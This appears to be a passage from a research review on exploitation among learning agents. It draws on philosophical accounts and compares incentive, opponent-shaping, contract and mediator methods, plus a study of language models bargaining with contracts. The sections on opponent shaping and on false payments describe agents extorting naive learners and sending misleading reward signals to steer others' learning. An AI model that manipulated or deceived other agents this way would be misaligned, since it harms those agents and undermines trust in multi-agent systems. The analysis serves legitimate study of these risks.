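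Roemer (1992), in *Second Thoughts on Property Relations and Exploitation*, gives a similar example. Bob has a small machine and could produce enough with it to live on. Andrea has a big one and offers him a job that would give him the same living for less work. Bob is better off taking the job, and Andrea lives on the profit. Roemer considers Bob exploited, but only because he assumes that the original distribution of machines was unjust.

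A withdrawal test can count an agent as exploited even if it gains from cooperating, but someone first has to decide what the agent is entitled to take when it withdraws. That may be easy for land or machines, but it is harder in a game like Cleanup, where no agent owns the apples or the river and the advantage comes from which role each agent has learned.

### Unfair gains

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that exploitation can benefit both sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), revised in 2022, illustrates this with a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The purchase leaves the hiker better off than no sale would, but worse off than a sale at a fair price. An earlier version of the entry describes a shop that raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 after a blizzard. A customer who needs the shovel badly enough still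 gains by buying it.

Chelărescu's measure excludes such cases because its baseline resembles no sale rather than a fair sale. To include them, we would need a definition of a fair sale, and there are several candidates. Suppose a worker who needs $2 an hour to live produces $10 an hour for an employer and receives $3. The surplus is $8, of which the employer gets $7 and the worker $1. One candidate is an equal split of the surplus, which would make this wage unfair. But if the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the sale creates a surplus of about $1 million and the hiker gets 99.9% of it, so the same rule would oddly imply that the seller is the one exploited.

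The problem with bargaining solutions is that they start from what each side would get without a deal, even if that is unfair. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a traveller whose hotel room has been burgled needs money quickly and has only a phone left to sell. With more time, the phone might fetch $1,000. Desperation lowers the price the traveller will accept, which lowers the price the Nash solution gives.

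Wertheimer's own standard is the price in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side can take special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. For Escape Room, that price depends on who else is in the market. In a large population of identical agents, each free to choose either role, the competitive payment is 5.5, because any lower payment would make the door the better job and any higher payment would make the lever the better job. But if some agents can only pull levers and others can only use doors, the scarcer side has the advantage. The payment would fall towards 1 if there were too many lever-pullers and rise towards 10 if there were too few.

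### Should the test be harm or division?

The main advantage of a harm test is that it needs no theory of fairness. It compares an agent's return only with what that agent would otherwise have had. A division test must compare returns across agents and choose a rule for sharing the surplus, and reasonable rules give different results. In the matching game that Stastny and colleagues describe, the Nash solution gives the two players 3 and 1.5, while an egalitarian rule gives them 2 each. Stastny and colleagues also report that experiments on which rules people prefer are inconclusive.

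Philosophers have a more general argument on the same side, called the non-worseness claim. Under this claim, an exchange can't be morally worse than no exchange if it is voluntary, benefits both sides, harms nobody else, and either side had the right to refuse it. For example, a shop that overcharges for a shovel still provides the buyer with a shovel. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers who study exploitation doubt the claim. It is also hard to apply to LIO, because a recipient there can't reject an incentive and so never really agrees to the exchange.

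A harm test also depends on a baseline that may itself result from unfair treatment. In Gathering, independent learners shoot at each other more when apples are scarce, which probably lowers what each can expect without a deal. If an agent accepts a poor deal to avoid being shot, the deal can pass the test because the alternative is so bad. An agent that gives incentives also has good reason to offer no more than it must, so a deal can pass the test even if it leaves the recipient with almost no gain.

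A harm test also differs from how people ordinarily use the word "exploitation". Ferguson's *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* reports a study in which people across the political spectrum understood exploitation as an unjust use of power to secure unequal outcomes. Someone who hears that an agent's exploitation is zero may therefore conclude that the agent was treated fairly, when the measure shows only that it did no worse than its baseline.

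Researchers don't have to choose one test. They can report exploitation and each agent's gain as a share of the surplus:

| Case | Return | Baseline | Exploitation | Share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent of an extortioner (factor 3) | 1.91 | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| Lever-puller paid 2, door reward 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11% |
| Lever-puller paid 1, door reward 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Unpaid lever-puller, door reward 10 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −11% |

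The Escape Room rows use standing still as the baseline. An incentive of 2, the most LIO can give in one step, gives the lever-puller a smaller share of the surplus than a player gets against this extortioner. Shares become unreliable when the surplus is small. In the modified game with a surplus of 0.1, a lever-puller who receives no incentive would have a share of −1,000%, so researchers should report the gains as well as the shares.

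It makes sense to check for harm first, because an agent below its security level has a clear reason to leave the arrangement under any view of fairness. Above that level, how the surplus is divided matters more, and researchers have to state which division rule they consider fair.

### Does exploitation need an exploiter?

Suppose two LIO agents in the modified Escape Room never learn to cooperate and both go to the door. Each loses 1, compared with 0 for independent learners, so each has an exploitation score of 1. But neither gains from the other's loss. Roemer rules out such cases by also requiring that everyone outside the exploited group be better off than they would be if the group withdrew. Without this condition, he notes, we might have exploitation "of man by nature". Most philosophers likewise require that the exploiter benefit.

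Both losses in the thesis meet this condition, since the losing agent's partner did better in each game than it would have alone. But one agent losing while another gains doesn't mean that anyone took advantage. Roemer's own counterexample is a society that supports people too ill to work. Its workers might be better off if they withdrew, and the people they support would be worse off, yet few would call the workers exploited.

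Some philosophers therefore add a condition about the exploiter's attitude. According to the encyclopedia, Ferguson holds that an exploiter gains unfairly and believes, or should have believed, that its gains wrong the other side. LIO agents have no beliefs about wronging anyone, so on this account neither agent in the thesis exploited its partner. A person who saw the lever-puller's losses and kept running the system for profit might still meet the condition.

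For learning agents, asking what caused the loss seems more useful. If the lever-puller's partner stopped paying because paying less served the partner's own objective, then the partner's pursuit of reward caused the loss, and "exploitation" is a reasonable name for it even without intent. The harvester's loss is different if, as seems likely, it overpaid because of LIO's tiny cost weight. Although the cleaner stopped working when its pay fell, any agent with a better alternative would do the same.

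An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing one agent's objective at a time. If the harvester stops losing when only its own cost weight goes up, its losses came mainly from how it learned to pay. If the lever-puller stops losing when its partner no longer benefits from cutting payments, the partner's self-interest caused the losses.

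## Which agents are exploited when agents differ?

Each of the thesis experiments paired two copies of the same algorithm. According to Chelărescu's review, most research on incentives uses agents with identical or very similar policies. Agents from different developers would differ in whether they can offer incentives, how well they can predict one another and what they value. In the published experiments, the less capable agent usually ends up with less than its partner but often still gets more than it would have alone, and sometimes the more capable agent may lose instead.

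### When only one agent can pay

When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner that could receive payments but not make them, the ordinary learner learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the LIO agent learned to defect. Cooperation is worth learning only for an agent that is offered a payment of more than 1. The LIO agent could make that offer but never received one, so its own probability of cooperating fell.

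The pair's joint reward was near −3, compared with −4 for mutual defection. Yang and colleagues plot only this sum. Each agent's return depends on how much the LIO agent pays per round:

| Payment for cooperating | Ordinary learner | LIO agent | Worse off than under mutual defection (−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | Ordinary learner |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | Neither |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | LIO agent |
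| 3 (the maximum) | 0 | −3 | LIO agent |

The ordinary learner must have received payments of more than 1 while it was learning to cooperate, since otherwise it would have learned to defect. It would count as exploited only if the payments later fell below 1. There is little reason to expect that here, because LIO's weight on the cost of payments was zero in this game, so nothing pushed them down. In the simplified analysis, the payment for cooperation rises at a constant rate until it reaches the cap of 3, where the LIO agent would be 1 worse off than under mutual defection. The trained networks may have stopped well short of the cap, since extra payment has little effect on an agent that already cooperates. A plot of the payments would show which agent, if either, ended up worse off.

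Evidence of a loss is clearer in the asymmetric Escape Room, where the ordinary learner averaged less than the 0 it could have earned by standing still.

In that game, Yang and colleagues also tested a weaker version of LIO that estimates a payment's effect from the episode in which it made the payment, instead of playing a new episode after the recipient has learned. It paid more than was needed to get the lever pulled, and its own return was much lower. So a giver that predicts its partner accurately can keep payments close to the minimum, and the recipient gets more when the giver predicts badly.

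### When one agent steers the other's learning

An agent can also influence how its partner learns without offering it incentives, by choosing actions that account for the partner's future updates, which is called opponent shaping. An early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, assumes that the partner is a naive learner, one that treats all other agents as a fixed part of the environment. A LOLA agent calculates how a small change in its policy would alter the partner's next learning step, and adjusts its policy to benefit from that. The method accounts for only one learning step ahead and requires knowledge of the partner's learning rule.

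M-FOS, the method introduced in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), removed both limitations. It treats a partner's whole training as one long game, in which each move sets M-FOS's policy for the next episode. The partner learns after each episode, and M-FOS is scored on its total reward over 100 episodes. By playing this long game many times against new partners, M-FOS learns through trial and error which sequence of policies earns the highest total. It can therefore accept a poor episode if that makes the partner more useful later.

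The researchers tested it on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as LIO's, but without payments. They trained M-FOS in two ways, with a standard policy-gradient method called PPO and with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to networks and keeps the best. The average returns per round against a naive learner were as follows:

| Naive learner's partner | Partner's return | Naive learner's return | Naive learner compared with mutual defection (−2) |
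|---|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 | +0.02 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 | +0.48 |
| M-FOS, genetic algorithm | −0.75 | −1.69 | +0.31 |
| M-FOS, PPO | −0.51 | −2.14 | −0.14 |

All three shaping agents earned more than the naive learner, but only the PPO version of M-FOS pushed the naive learner's payoff below the mutual-defection level. The naive learner earned much more against LOLA than against another naive learner.

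The loss of 0.14 is small, and the paper's tables give no spread across the ten runs. However, M-FOS's own return shows that the naive learner can have gained almost nothing. If one player earns u per round in this game, and u is at least −1, the other can earn at most

−3 − 2u

With u at −0.51, the limit is −1.98, so M-FOS was taking almost all of the gain available from cooperation, even before counting the rounds in which the pair wasted some of it.

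Any player can secure −2 by always defecting, so the naive learner ended up with less than it could have guaranteed itself. M-FOS first plays tit for tat, copying its partner's last move, until the partner is cooperating enough. It then alternates between defection and an extortion-like policy under which the partner still benefits a little from cooperating. The naive learner changes its policy in small steps and never catches up with these switches. The same kind of delay lets an agent keep working after its incentives have stopped.

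Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against a partner that learns much faster. This partner sees M-FOS's next policy in advance and takes a thousand learning steps to find its best response. M-FOS earned −0.71. By the formula above, its partner earned at most −1.58, and it can't have earned much less than −2, because it could always defect. The partner therefore earned much less than M-FOS but wasn't exploited in Chelărescu's sense.

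An agent that is aware of how others learn can still be exploited, though. The genetic version of M-FOS held LOLA to −2.09 while earning −0.73 itself. The PPO version instead ended up close to mutual cooperation with LOLA, at about −1 each.

In Chicken, whether a naive learner counts as exploited depends on the baseline. Lu and colleagues use a harsh version in which each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −100 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. Two naive learners earned about 0 each, but a naive learner earned −0.97 against LOLA and −1.03 against M-FOS, a loss of about 1 relative to independent learning. But a driver who always swerves can't get less than −1, so the naive learner lost almost nothing relative to its security level. Two LOLA agents averaged about −86 each, because LOLA tends to go straight to make its partner swerve.

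The Coin Game produced a larger loss. A red and a blue player collect red and blue coins on a 3 by 3 grid. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2.

| Pair | Ordinary PPO learner | M-FOS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two PPO learners | 4.25 each | – | 8.50 |
| PPO learner and M-FOS | −24.62 | 44.26 | 19.64 |
| Two M-FOS agents | – | 20.56 each | 41.12 |

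When M-FOS replaced one of the two ordinary learners, the pair's total return more than doubled, but the remaining learner's return fell by about 29. That learner became more cooperative, picking up more coins of its own colour. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) presents this result as M-FOS guiding its partner towards socially optimal cooperation. The description fits the learner's behaviour but not the payoffs, because the learner earned far less than it would have with another ordinary learner, and the pair earned less than half of what two M-FOS agents did.

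Later methods exploit naive learners too. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reports that all the shaping methods it compared produced extortion-like policies in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In repeated matching pennies, the paper's own method, Shaper, won 0.9 per round from a naive learner, which could have secured an average of 0 by choosing at random. A method that used only one step of history won almost nothing. The learner's loss therefore depended partly on how much history was available to its opponent.

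### When only one agent has guilt

Some researchers give agents inequity aversion, which lowers an agent's training reward when it earns more or less than others. The penalty for earning more is called guilt. Edward Hughes and colleagues found in 2018 that inequity aversion helps groups cooperate in social dilemmas that unfold over many steps. According to Chelărescu's review, they also noted that agents without guilt can exploit agents that have it.

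LIO's Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this could happen and what limits it. Suppose guilt subtracts b times an agent's lead over its partner from its training reward. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 0 and leads by 3, so its training reward is −3b. Cooperating would give it −1, so it prefers to cooperate when b is above 1/3. If the partner defects, the agent gets −3 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. It is not ahead in either case, so guilt has no effect and it does better by defecting.

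A guilt-prone agent that starts out cooperating with a guiltless defector earns 1 less per round than it would if both defected, until it learns to defect too. A partner that mixes cooperation with defection, as M-FOS does, might prolong this loss.

Guilt could be a more lasting disadvantage in games like Harvest and Cleanup. An agent that is ahead in apples has less reason to pick another, which leaves more for a guiltless partner. With two agents, guilt should mostly even out their returns, because the guilt penalty disappears once the partner catches up. In larger groups, the disadvantage can be greater. If the penalty compares an agent with each of the others separately, an agent that trails the one with the most apples may still hold back because it is ahead of the one with the fewest.

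The strength of the penalty also matters. In their Cleanup comparison, Yang and colleagues gave every agent a guilt weight of 0.05, so a lead of 20 in recent reward counted only as much as a single apple. Because all the agents had the same weight, the comparison can't show what would happen if only some of them had guilt.

An agent that gives up apples because of guilt may still be better off than it would have been alone. Suppose independent learners collect 5 apples each in Cleanup, and guilt leads one agent to clean so much that the pair collects 40. If that agent gets 10 of them, it has twice its baseline, though only a quarter of the total. To show that guilt caused exploitation, an experiment would have to train the same agent with and without guilt among the same guiltless partners and compare the apples it collected. The agent's return should exclude the guilt penalty, because the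 penalty changes what the agent learns without taking any apples away.

Chelărescu takes the finding on guilt to suggest that agents that reward one another need to be similar, since an agent incapable of a behaviour such as deception should be vulnerable to it. But similarity is not enough, because the unrewarded lever-puller and its partner in his thesis ran the same algorithm. Similarity did help M-FOS agents, which earned −1.01 each when paired with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but their training included a schedule designed to get them to cooperate with each other. In Chicken, two identical LOLA agents did worse than any mixed pair in the experiment.

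### False payments and ignored ones

LIO assumes that recipients learn from the payments they receive and that those payments are worth something. *PIMbot* tested violations of both assumptions with simulated robots.

In one test, an agent ignored all incoming incentives and learned only from the environment, though it still gave incentives to others. It consistently earned more reward than its partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Escape Room with two and four agents. Because incentives could not induce it to pull the lever in Escape Room, the others had to. Groups with this agent also solved Escape Room sooner than groups of ordinary LIO agents. Two agents needed about 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000, and four needed 10,500 instead of 14,000. One likely reason is that the agents had less to work out about who would pull the lever.

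This could be harmless to the partner in the two-agent game, provided the incentives it receives make up for its loss of 1. The Prisoner's Dilemma is riskier for the partner. The agent that ignored incentives reached the highest reward available to it, which is possible only if it defects while its partner cooperates. The partner then gets −3 from the environment and needs at least 1 per round in incentives to match mutual defection. *PIMbot* compares the results with ordinary LIO agents rather than independent learners, so we can see which agents did better but not whether any fell below its baseline.

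In another test, an agent sent every other agent a reward of 50 regardless of what they did, whereas a LIO reward in Escape Room can't exceed 2. The groups sometimes solved the game during about the first 1,800 episodes, while they were still exploring, but then cooperation broke down. A reward that is the same for every action contains no information about which action is better, and one this large makes it hard to detect the differences that matter, such as the penalty of 1 for a move.

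These false rewards also make the exploitation score misleading if they count as income, because a recipient can then collect up to 250 in a five-step episode and score zero. If they don't count, its return is whatever it got from the environment, which is 0 for an agent that stands still. The second figure is more sensible because no agent gave up any reward to fund the payments. A recipient's return should therefore include only payments that have real value to it, even though it may also learn from worthless ones. For example, an agent that pulls the lever for a worthless payment of 2 learns as if it had earned 1, but its actual return is −1.

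Chelărescu's review argues more generally that an agent that accepts rewards from others is trusting them to judge which of its actions are good. That is safe if the others want the same things it does, but a competitor could use those rewards to teach it a policy that serves only the competitor. He cites a definition of deception as "false communication that tends to benefit the communicator".

Deception in this sense and exploitation can occur separately. The lever-puller in the thesis lost because real incentives stopped, not because of a false signal. In the test with false rewards, the agents received misleading signals, but if they stopped moving, they did no worse than independent learners that stand still. Deception exploits an agent only if the false signal leads it to do something that harms it and benefits the sender.

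### Payments between language models

Language models differ in how willing they are to cooperate and how well they understand an offer. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 in all combinations and reported each model's average payoff with and without payment contracts. Their study therefore tests exploitation more directly than most experiments with learning agents.

The models played four games once each per match, with instructions to maximise their own points:

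- the Prisoner's Dilemma
- a public goods game with three players
- the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other's price
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the proceeds

In the contract condition, each player first proposed a contract, all players voted on the proposals, and they could then accept or reject the winner. The researchers ran each combination three times. They rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate:

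| Model | No contracts | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.13 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.45 |

Every model did better on average with contracts. GPT-4o had the clearest loss, in the games without payments. It cooperated about half the time in most of those games, while the other models almost always defected. A player that always defects is guaranteed at least 0 in all four games, so GPT-4o fell below its security level through its own choices, and its partners benefited. Contracts raised its score by 0.58.

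The gains from contracts were uneven. Full cooperation gives the players the highest total payoff in these games, so when the Gemini models averaged more than 1, their opponents must have received less than they would have under full cooperation. Claude's average was about half as high, with a wide margin of ±0.29. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, a problem that mostly went away in simulations where weaker models gradually became rarer. GPT-4o's score under contracts fell to 0.37 in those simulations.

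A player could still have lost under a particular contract. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that the models played, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose a badly drafted contract makes a lone defector transfer 0.5 to the cooperator. The models still have an incentive to defect, because defecting against a cooperator yields 2.5 and mutual cooperation yields 2. A model that accepts the contract and cooperates with a defector gets 0.5, less than the 1 it would get under mutual defection.

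Flawed contracts were fairly common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. In the trust game, where the two players have different roles, the success rate was 83% for Claude's proposals but only 50% to 67% for those of the other models. Separating the plotted payoffs for every pairing of models by role and by contract would show whether the models that drafted or judged contracts badly also lost out under them.

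## Can refusal, contracts or better learning prevent exploitation?

Chelărescu tried to protect agents by letting them refuse incentives. This reduced exploitation, but the agents also stopped cooperating. Other researchers have proposed contracts, mediators and different learning rules, mostly to bring about cooperation rather than to protect individual agents. Several of these methods guarantee an agent a minimum return, but the minimum varies by method, and another agent can often keep nearly all of the surplus.

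### An action for refusing payments

Chelărescu gave each LIO agent an extra action that discards all incoming incentives, though the sender still loses what it sent. He hoped that senders, after being refused, would learn to send at least as much as the recipient gives up by cooperating.

He tested the idea in the modified Escape Room, where the door reward is 1.1 and one agent had previously pulled the lever without receiving an incentive. With refusal available, exploitation fell, but neither agent learned to offer the other a large enough incentive to go to the lever. Both stayed at the start and earned 0, as independent learners did.

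Refusal is hard to learn as a bargaining tool because LIO's incentives are never negative. If an agent earns r from the environment and another agent sends it x, it gets r + x by accepting and r by refusing, so refusing a positive incentive always lowers its immediate reward. Refusing can help only later, if the giver learns to offer more. Ordinary policy gradient does not account for this delayed benefit, or for the delayed benefit of giving incentives. Agents should therefore learn to accept every incentive, and most refusals probably come from exploration or untrained policies.

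Even accidental refusals can do a lot of harm in this game. Suppose a recipient accepts a share q of its payments and the giver sends x for each pull of the lever. The recipient breaks even only if qx is at least 1. The giver pays x either way, so it breaks even only if x is at most 1.1. Both conditions can hold only if

q ≥ 1/1.1 ≈ 91%

An untrained agent that accepts or refuses incentives at random accepts only half of them, so even LIO's maximum incentive of 2 would, on average, only offset the penalty for pulling the lever. This may be why cooperation never started. The calculation assumes that an agent can move and refuse in the same step, as the thesis's conclusion describes. However, the formal definition lists refusal as a separate action, and an agent that used its turn to refuse couldn't pull the lever. With the original door reward of 10, the giver could offer the maximum incentive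 without a loss, so an acceptance rate of 50% would be enough for both agents to break even. Repeating the experiment with that reward would help show whether refusal or the tiny surplus prevented cooperation.

Refusal also can't prevent the loss that a lever-puller suffers once it stops receiving incentives. There is nothing left to refuse, so the agent has to stop working instead. Refusal doesn't help an agent that gives away too much reward either, as Chelărescu acknowledges. The cleaner in his Cleanup experiment had no reason to refuse rewards that left it with 100, and the harvester would have lost the reward it gave away even if the cleaner had refused it.

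As future work, he proposes a refusal rule that looks ahead in the way LIO's incentive function does. The recipient would estimate how accepting a payment would change its own policy, and how that change would affect its return. He didn't test this rule. To work, it would have to include payments in the estimated return, because pulling the lever looks harmful if only environmental rewards count. It would also have to look far enough ahead. One update after the recipient accepts a payment of 1.5, the giver is probably still paying about 1.5, so accepting looks beneficial even if payments end a thousand updates later.

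### Contracts that every agent must accept

A contract lets an agent judge the terms before it does any work. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies contracts that transfer reward between agents depending on their actions. One agent proposes a contract at the start. If all the agents accept, it takes effect; otherwise they play the original game. Agents that have signed can still take any action, but while the contract is in force the transfers are automatic, so no agent can withhold reward it agreed to give.

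Their first example is the same Prisoner's Dilemma that LIO plays, with a contract under which any defector pays the other player 1.5:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Defect** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Under the contract, cooperating is better by 0.5 whatever the other player does. Each player can expect −1 with it and −2 without it, so both accept. The contract also protects a cooperator whose partner defects by mistake. The cooperator then gets −1.5, which is still better than mutual defection in the original game.

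Christoffersen and colleagues prove that when agents in a fully observed Markov game can write sufficiently detailed contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes the group's total return. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. This rules out empty threats, such as a threat not to clean under a contract that makes cleaning worthwhile. The proof uses a contract with a fine large enough to stop any agent from departing from the best joint policy, and a payment at signing that divides the surplus.

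The baseline is what each agent would get if the group rejected the contract. In equilibrium no agent accepts less, but the proposer has no reason to offer more. The proposer therefore gets

the highest possible total − what the others would get without a contract

In Escape Room with a door reward of 10, both agents get 0 without a contract. If the agent that will use the door proposes the contract, it pays the lever-puller 1 and keeps 9. If the lever-puller proposes it, the lever-puller ends up with the 9. Exploitation is zero in both cases. Christoffersen and colleagues recognise that such splits can be unfair and suggest limiting the size of transfers, though this may reduce the total. When there are several proposers, an agent may use its own contract to improve what it would get by rejecting someone else's, and the group may then fall short of its highest total.

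Researchers tested contracts with two, four and eight agents in five games, including Harvest, Cleanup and a traffic game in which cars have to let an ambulance through. They chose the form of each contract by hand, and the agents learned the size of the payment. In Cleanup, for example, an agent received up to 0.2 from the others for each piece of waste it removed. Standard deep reinforcement learning worked well in the simplest games but struggled in larger versions of Cleanup, possibly because the agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to play under them.

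The researchers therefore divided training into two phases. Agents first played under randomly chosen contracts, then learned which ones to propose and accept while their play stayed fixed. In the complex games, this method almost always matched or beat a central controller trained to maximise the group's total reward. The results are group totals, so they don't show whether every agent did better than its baseline. The veto was also weaker in training than in the theory, because the second phase counted the votes of only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer. With eight agents, five could not block a given contract.

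A veto protects an agent only if the agent can estimate what a contract is worth. If it overestimates the value, it may accept a loss. Badly drafted terms can have the same effect, and Tewolde and colleagues found that the language models they tested proposed such terms fairly often.

### Letting a mediator act

Agents can also delegate their decisions to a mediator, a program that chooses actions for them. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes one in which each agent submits an action and states whether the mediator may replace it. The mediator calculates what the submitted actions would give each agent, then looks for replacements that give the delegating agents the highest total payoff without giving any of them less than the submitted actions would have.

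In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection pays each player 1 and mutual cooperation pays each 2. If both players submit "defect" but delegate the action to a mediator, the mediator makes them both cooperate. With two players, delegating an action never gives a lower return than taking that action directly. With three or more, an agent may do better by staying out while the others delegate. The guarantee also covers only agents that delegate, so the mediator may harm one that doesn't.

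An earlier design, which McAleer and colleagues call the Punishing Mediator, deliberately harms agents that don't delegate to it. In a restaurant-booking example, if one agent doesn't delegate, the mediator sends all the others to the same restaurant as that agent, so hardly anyone gets a table. This is meant to make everyone delegate, but while agents are still learning, at least one nearly always doesn't, and much of the harm falls on those that do. In simulations, learning agents delegated more often and earned more with the Pareto Mediator than with the Punishing Mediator.

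The Pareto Mediator guarantees only that no agent does worse than it would under the actions the agents submit, and those actions may already leave an agent badly off. If one player submits "cooperate" and the other "defect", they get 0 and 3. The mediator can't raise the first player's payoff without lowering the second's, so it changes nothing. The first player could have secured 1 by submitting "defect".

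This mediator doesn't move reward between agents either, so it can't solve Escape Room. If both agents submit "stand still", sending one to the lever would lower that agent's reward by 1, so the mediator leaves them where they are. They could toss a coin for the roles and earn 4.5 each on average, but the mediator checks each agent's payoff from one definite set of actions, not the average over coin tosses.

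Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, relax this by applying their conditions to average returns. Their mediator learns alongside the agents, which decide at regular intervals whether to commit to it. It maximises the total return of the committed agents under two conditions:

- An agent that commits should get at least what it would get by staying out, if the others' choices stay the same.
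- An agent that stays out should get no more than it would by committing.

The first is a participation condition, which considers what happens if only one agent refuses. If the mediator estimates that a committed agent would do better by refusing, it gives that agent's reward more weight in its own training until refusing no longer looks better.

One of their experiments tested this condition in a Prisoner's Dilemma with an added action that lets the second player sacrifice itself, giving the first player 5 and the second 0. Mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 2. When the mediator only maximised the players' total payoff, it learned to sacrifice the second player, which then refused to commit. With the conditions in place, the mediator chose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice about 40%, and both players almost always committed.

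At those rates the second player gets about 1.2 and the first about 3.2. The second player is better off than under mutual defection but receives less than a tenth of the surplus. If the mediator had reached the mixture with the highest total that the conditions allow, the second player would have received exactly 1 and none of the surplus.

The second condition discourages free-riding. In a public goods game, three players each decide whether to contribute one unit, and the contributions are doubled and shared equally. Without the condition, two players committed and contributed while the third kept its unit and still received a share of the doubled contributions. With it, the mediator contributed only 77% of the time when just two players had committed, close to the 75% at which the third gains nothing by staying out. The average reward rose from 0.65 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. But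 by cooperating less when someone stays out, this mediator also lowers the baseline, so an agent may commit partly because staying out has become worse.

The length of a commitment also affects how the agents share the gains. Ivanov and colleagues tested a two-step game in which mutual defection gives both players 0 at each step. Mutual cooperation gives the first player −1 and the second 4 in the first step, and gives both players 2 in the second step. The policies the players learned lead to approximately these returns:

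| When players can commit | First player | Second player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately at each step | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Only for the whole game | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The first player stays out of the first step if it can decide on each step separately. When a single decision covers both steps, it accepts a loss in the first to get the gain in the second. Its return is still above 0, but half of what it could get by refusing only the first step.

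Both kinds of mediator need information about the agents' rewards, and the agents have to trust them. McAleer and colleagues found that when their mediator had incorrect information about the agents' rewards, the agents stopped delegating and their results fell to about the same level as without a mediator. Agents that are free to leave can limit their losses, but only if they notice they are losing.

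### Exchanging and sharing rewards

Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, a method that needs no central program. When an agent's latest result is at least as good as it expected, it announces its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the announced reward. The announcing agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own.

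Suppose an agent repeatedly defects against a cooperator in LIO's Prisoner's Dilemma. Under DRIVE, the defector announces its reward of 0 and the cooperator replies with −3. The defector's adjusted reward falls to −3 and the cooperator's rises to 0. With these payments, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Because the payments are differences between actual rewards, they adjust automatically when all the rewards grow or shrink. DRIVE maintained cooperation through most of the changes that disrupted LIO, and cooperation dipped only briefly under the rest.

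Whether this protects the cooperator depends on whether the exchanged rewards are real payments or only guide learning. If they are real payments, the cooperator gets 0, compared with −2 from mutual defection. If they only guide learning, it gets −3 until its partner learns to cooperate. With more than two agents, the payments may not balance. In this example, a defector that exploits two neighbours equally loses 3, but each neighbour's adjusted reward rises by 3, so someone would have to fund the remaining 3.

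The swap suits games in which everyone can cooperate in the same way. In Escape Room, if only the agent at the door announced its reward, DRIVE would swap its 10 for the lever-puller's −1, leaving the agent at the door worse off than if it had stood still. Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Harvest and a coin-collecting game, none of which needs such unequal roles. They acknowledge that DRIVE relies on truthful replies. An agent that falsely reported a low average could penalise a neighbour that had done nothing wrong.

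In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022), agents share a percentage of their rewards instead of rewarding one another for particular actions. Each agent starts by keeping 99% of its reward and dividing the rest among the others. It occasionally tries a small random change in these shares. If its return falls during the trial, it moves the shares in the opposite direction, and otherwise it leaves them alone. An agent whose return keeps improving therefore has little reason to share more.

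The shares always add up to 100%, so sharing creates no new reward. This is the only property that Gemp and colleagues guarantee, and their evidence that individuals benefit comes from experiments. In a five-agent version of Cleanup, D3C raised both individual returns and the group's total compared with ordinary learners. When the researchers trained agents only to maximise the total, two always cleaned while the other three ate. The D3C agents took turns, and all finished with a positive return.

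If both agents in Escape Room shared their rewards equally, each would get half of 10 and half of −1, or 4.5. But the lever-puller gains only if part of its partner's reward is transferred to it. If the agents only learn from a mixture of both rewards, the lever-puller still gets −1 and has learned to treat its partner's success as its own. D3C's learning rule might not detect that loss, because in the theory behind it, the rule responds to the mixed reward.

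Gemp and colleagues also cite the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which helps explain why each of these methods lacks some desirable property. When participants have private information about what outcomes are worth to them, no mechanism can always achieve the highest total value, balance its budget, make participation worthwhile for everyone and make following the rules each participant's best choice. Christoffersen and colleagues avoid this problem in theory by assuming that everyone in a contract knows everyone else's rewards.

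### Risking only past gains

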